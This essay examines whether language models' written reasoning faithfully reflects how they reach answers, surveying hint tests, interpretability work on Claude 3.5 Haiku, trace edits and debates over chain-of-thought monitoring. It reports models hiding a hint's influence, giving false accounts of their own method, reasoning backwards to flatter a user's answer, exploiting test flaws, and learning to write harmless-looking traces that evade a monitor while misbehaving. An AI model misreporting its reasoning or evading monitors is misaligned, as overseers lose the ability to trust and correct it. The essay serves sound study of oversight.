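Suppose a language model is asked to multiply 36 by 47. It writes that 6 × 47 is 282 and 30 × 47 is 1,410, and then answers 1,692. The steps lead to the answer, but the model may have reached it some other way. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can solve much harder problems without writing any steps, so writing the steps does not show that the model used them. Even a model that used every step may have left out something else that influenced its answer.

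### What makes a trace faithful

According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a faithful trace does not have to describe every calculation in the network, but it must include all the important causes of the answer and correctly describe how they led to it. The paper sets four conditions: changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend on the steps and not on some other reason that they disguise, the trace should leave out no important cause, and the reasoning should be sound.

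The last condition doesn't belong with the others, because a trace can be a faithful record of a mistake. Someone who forgets to carry the four and gets 1,652 may describe those steps accurately. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions necessary, but they also say the last one isn't strict, because a model can reason badly.

Correct steps can be useful even when they are unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. Anyone can check that 282 and 1,410 add up to 1,692. In an example from the 2025 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the explanation to check the diagnosis, but can't tell from it that the model may go wrong with a patient who only superficially resembles those earlier cases.

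The plausibility of a model's written reasoning is poor evidence that it shows how the model reached its answer. Models learn from text in which people explain themselves, so they can write a convincing explanation whether or not it is true.

An explanation may also help someone predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then predicted what it would answer about a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. If the predictors are right in a proportion *a* of cases without the explanation and *b* with it, the score is

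(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. To take invented figures, a rise from 80% to 86% gives 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The real scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%, and reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users.

A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own judgements much as an onlooker would. If models did the same, the other models' explanations should have helped just as much.

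However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

Mayne and colleagues measure an explanation's faithfulness by how well it helps predict a model's answers, but an explanation can help with prediction without describing how the model reached those answers. For example, a model that bases its answers on a patient's age might give an explanation based on cholesterol. If age and cholesterol usually rise together, that explanation would often lead to correct predictions. Changing one or two facts about the patient would expose the mismatch in some cases, but not when age and cholesterol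 change together.

### The hint test

Researchers most commonly test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that might change the model's answer, then checking whether the trace mentions it. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model answers B the first time and C the second, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful trace should mention it. Researchers count only these cases, because a faithful trace need not mention a hint that had no effect.

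In an invented example, a model answers 500 questions. When a hint is added, its answer changes to the hinted option in 120 of them, and in 30 of those the trace mentions relying on the hint. The acknowledgement rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If 20 of the 120 changes would have happened without the hint, and none of those traces mentions it, the rate for the remaining 100 is 30%.

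Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' explanations never mentioned position. The shoppers who judged nylon stockings also overlooked the effect of position.

Those models had not received the later kind of training, in which models learn to write long traces. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test two models that had received this training. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

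Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs, and the hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint most often (89.9%) and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash least often (39.7%). The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to their tendency to agree with people (53.9%).

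These percentages depend heavily on the test, and also on what counts as acknowledging a hint, so they don't measure the share of a model's traces that are faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study, but Barez and colleagues cite another in which it mentioned hints 59% of the time. In a third study, which Young describes, it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

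Young searched for key words and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it, but brevity could also explain much of the difference, because final answers usually leave out most of what is in the trace. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

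In an example from *CRoS* (2026), a block of data attached to a question listed a wrong answer, 0.24609375. Two models answered correctly without this hint and switched to the wrong figure with it, but only one mentioned the hint in its trace.

Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a trace can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. Suppose a model reads that a professor favours C, then writes two arguments for C and answers C. The arguments may have produced the answer, and the hint may have led the model to think of them. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint missing from a trace can change the answer by changing what the trace says. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other tests.

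Their distinction is useful because a trace that leaves out a cause can still help someone find a bad argument. But the omission can still mislead, since a reader of the two arguments would not know that the model would have argued for B if the professor had favoured B. Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that many omissions come from tight limits on length, because models allowed more computation mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. That explanation does not fit Chen's results well, because the traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

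Traces can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), looked for models that contradicted themselves, for instance by answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Each trace may give sensible-looking reasons, but a tendency to say yes would explain both answers. A single contradiction could be an ordinary mistake, so the evidence has to come from a pattern. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes omissions that involve no contradiction, in traces that contain no false statements but leave out important parts of the decision, so that nobody could predict the model's action from them.

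A high acknowledgement rate would not settle whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer, either. Barez and colleagues point out that a trace can mention the hint but leave out other causes of the answer, or include steps that had no effect on it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The hint test compares a model's input with its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the steps in between in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replaced part of the network. Only a few features are active at a time, and many match something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then checked the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

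Researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They found that it used two routes at once. One added rough sizes, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but it does not match the steps the researchers had traced.

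Another experiment confirmed that Haiku uses the last-digit feature to add. In a list of scientific references, Haiku had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The year is 36 more than 1959, the year before the journal began. Haiku gave 1995, using the same feature for 6 plus 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Haiku gave 1998 instead.

The result is limited in two ways. Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation was not a reasoning trace and could not have helped produce 95. The copy also captures only part of the original network. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, so they could have missed some carrying. Even so, Haiku left out the rough estimate, which did affect its answer.

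Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the adjustments that made its predictions more accurate. Its explanation therefore doesn't have to match its method. Lindsey told Scientific American that people may not really know how they do sums in their heads either.

The researchers also examined steps that Haiku wrote before its answer. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, it really did work out the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by five, which it could not do directly. When the person asking said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. It had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. (The cosine is in fact about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so the step was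 nearly right without being a calculation.)

One of their checks, which does not require looking inside the model, was to change the answer that the person suggested. Haiku's steps in the cosine problem changed to reach whatever answer the person gave, while in the square-root problem it kept to the correct result. A reader who saw only one trace from each problem could not have told which was the real calculation.

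### Changing the written steps

Researchers can also edit a trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues introduced tests that cut traces short, added mistakes or replaced the whole trace with full stops. Invented results for the multiplication of 47 by 36 illustrate how such edits could affect the answer.

| Edit | Model's answer | Possible explanations |
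|---|---|---|
| Change 282 to 292 | 1,702 | The model used the written number |
| Change 282 to 292 | 1,692 | The model ignored the number, or noticed the mistake and corrected it |
| Delete the line with 282 | 1,692 | The model did not need the line, though it may use it when it is there |
| Delete the line with 282 | A wrong answer | The model needed the line, or the gap confused it |

The first result, in which the answer goes up by exactly ten, would be the most informative. It is what should happen if the model treats "292" as a number and adds it to 1,410, so it would be evidence that the written step affects the answer through its ordinary meaning, and not just by giving the network more tokens to work with.

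An answer that stays the same after an edit is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which Lanham's team deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", and the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144. The model may still have used the step when it was there, because networks often have more than one route to an answer, and when researchers block one, another may take over. An answer that changes can also mislead, because the edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model normally works.

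Sometimes models make the mistakes themselves. In one of Barez's examples, a model calculates the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16 instead of 13. A few lines later it uses 13 without comment and gets the perimeter right, so the 13 must have come from something other than the written step.

Cutting a trace short shows when the model had enough to answer. If it gives the same answer after two steps as after ten, the last eight probably did not produce it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates the question of when a model can answer from the question of whether an error in the trace affects what it writes next. A model might be able to answer without a trace and still follow one that contains an error.

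None of these edits would reveal a cause that the trace leaves out. If a hint leads a model to write two arguments for C, deleting the arguments may well change its answer, and the trace would then pass the test without mentioning the hint.

### Three views of what traces are worth

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace is not enough to explain an answer. Apart from the experiments, their main argument is that transformers do many things at once. When a model divides 24 by 3, it may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise a line of the eight times table and calculate the result, while its trace describes long division. A trace that describes one series of steps will tend to leave out the others.

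Barez and colleagues think unfaithful reasoning traces, which misrepresent how a model reached its answer, matter most where mistakes are dangerous. In their example, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its trace reports no obstacles ahead, so the engineers look for the wrong fault. They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 research papers that involved traces. It classified 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 on medicine, as having methods or safety claims that would fail if the traces were unfaithful.

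Their evidence justifies the warning, but parallel processing does not make faithful traces impossible. A single English sentence can say that Haiku estimated the size of a sum while working out its last digit. Haiku seems not to have said this because it had not learned to report what it was doing, and better training might change that. Barez and colleagues would let people keep using traces, but they want anyone who treats a trace as an explanation to test it and publish the results.

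Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". Their best evidence comes from small transformers that they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search program. The record lists the squares A* has yet to explore and those it has finished with. Because the format is strict, a computer can check whether each step in a model's own record is valid. The models often found a correct path after writing an invalid record.

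The researchers then trained other models on traces that belonged to different mazes. These models did about as well as the ones trained on the right traces, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed right and wrong traces. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that a consistent pattern may help a model even if the steps have nothing to do with the problem. A long trace also does not always mean that the problem is hard. A model trained on difficult mazes wrote extremely long traces for mazes with no walls between the start and the goal, and still failed to solve them.

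They also cite an experiment with people who could not check the answers themselves. Seeing a trace or a summary of one made them trust the model more, whether it was right or wrong. This result is a good reason to be careful with words like "thinking" and with showing traces to users as if they were explanations.

The maze results show that a trace can help without meaning what it appears to mean. They are weaker evidence about large models trained on human writing, because those models might use the written number 282 as people do. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but think this may be accidental, so readers can't rely on it. They also dismiss the "aha" that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes, arguing that a model has no internal state that could change at that moment. This goes too far, because Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku had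 to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before it began the next line. Altering those features changed how likely the line was to end with that word. A model can evidently prepare something before writing it, though this doesn't show that "aha" marks a discovery.

Korbak, Balesni and some forty colleagues, many of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are more optimistic. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), they argue that people can use traces to watch for dangerous behaviour, even if the traces are incomplete. They give two reasons. Models tend to write down what they are doing, and have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. More importantly, a transformer has to write out steps to solve some long problems, so if the most dangerous plans require long reasoning, part of that reasoning will have to appear in the trace.

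This argument explains why the hint test may understate how faithful written reasoning is. A model can copy an answer from a hint without written steps, so it can easily leave the hint out of its reasoning. Omitting 282 would be harder if the model needed that number later. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task.

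But a model that has to write out some of its reasoning can still leave parts out. Korbak and colleagues admit that a trace could contain harmless-looking steps while the network works out the rest internally. They also say that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require a trace as models get better at reasoning without one. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that this is happening. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) agrees that such progress casts doubt on the future of monitoring, but reports that extra training can make traces more informative.

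Training can also make the trace less revealing. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer, which gives it no direct incentive to make the trace look harmless. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which the reward also depended on whether a program detected misbehaviour in the trace. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave.

The three groups agree that a trace is not a complete account of how a model reached its answer. They disagree about whether its words reliably mean what they seem to mean. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kambhampati's group calls it unwise to depend on traces for monitoring where safety is critical. Korbak and colleagues reply, in effect, that models tend to use words as people do because they learn from ordinary text. Edits like the change from 282 to 292 can test, one task at a time, whether the words mean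 what they seem to mean. Monitoring traces that sometimes contain a warning is better than nothing, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Whether the trace is the thought

Someone who accepts Müller's thesis might think that all this testing is unnecessary:

1. Thought is language.
2. The trace is language.
3. So the trace is the thought.

Müller and Saussure wrote about people, not language models, so anything their theses imply about a model's written reasoning is an inference rather than a view either of them held.

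The argument is invalid as it stands. It has the same form as arguing that a parrot is a sparrow because sparrows are birds and a parrot is a bird. Müller also held that there is no language without thought, which gives the argument more support than this comparison suggests. If a trace is real language, then some thought goes with it, but not necessarily the thought that produced the answer. In the experiments on choice blindness, people explained why they had chosen a photograph that they had actually rejected. On Müller's view they were thinking as they spoke, but this thinking came after the choice and could not have led to it.

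Müller told Galton that he also allowed for unpronounced words. If a model could have unwritten words too, they might produce the answer while the written ones gave a different account. The conclusion therefore requires another premise, that only the written words matter. That is a factual claim about a particular model, and Müller's thesis gives no reason to believe it. He might also reject the second premise, since he refused to call a parrot's words language.

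Haiku's internal features are not obviously words. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features carried out the central part of the computation in all three languages. The researchers compare this to translating concepts into a universal mental language, although English remains Haiku's default for output. Müller could call the features signs, since he accepted figures and raised fingers as signs, but nobody communicates with these features, so they are closer to Fodor's Mentalese. A trace in English would then be something like a translation of them, and it could be wrong.

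The structuring thesis doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. If Saussure was right, a model that learned from text might owe its distinct ideas to language, and its traces would show which distinctions it can draw. But his claim is about where ideas come from, not which ones someone uses on a particular occasion. A doctor who has the ideas of age and cholesterol can base a decision on one and mention the other. Similarly, Haiku could explain carrying, but researchers found that it used different steps in its own addition.

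On the expressive view, a trace could be a report to a reader or a set of notes for the model's own use. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so there is little reason to expect an accurate report. Training does favour accurate notes, even if nobody else reads them. If a model needs to add 282 to something later, writing the wrong number will usually lead to a wrong answer. This pressure applies only to what the model needs to use again, so a model can choose C because a professor did without ever writing that down.
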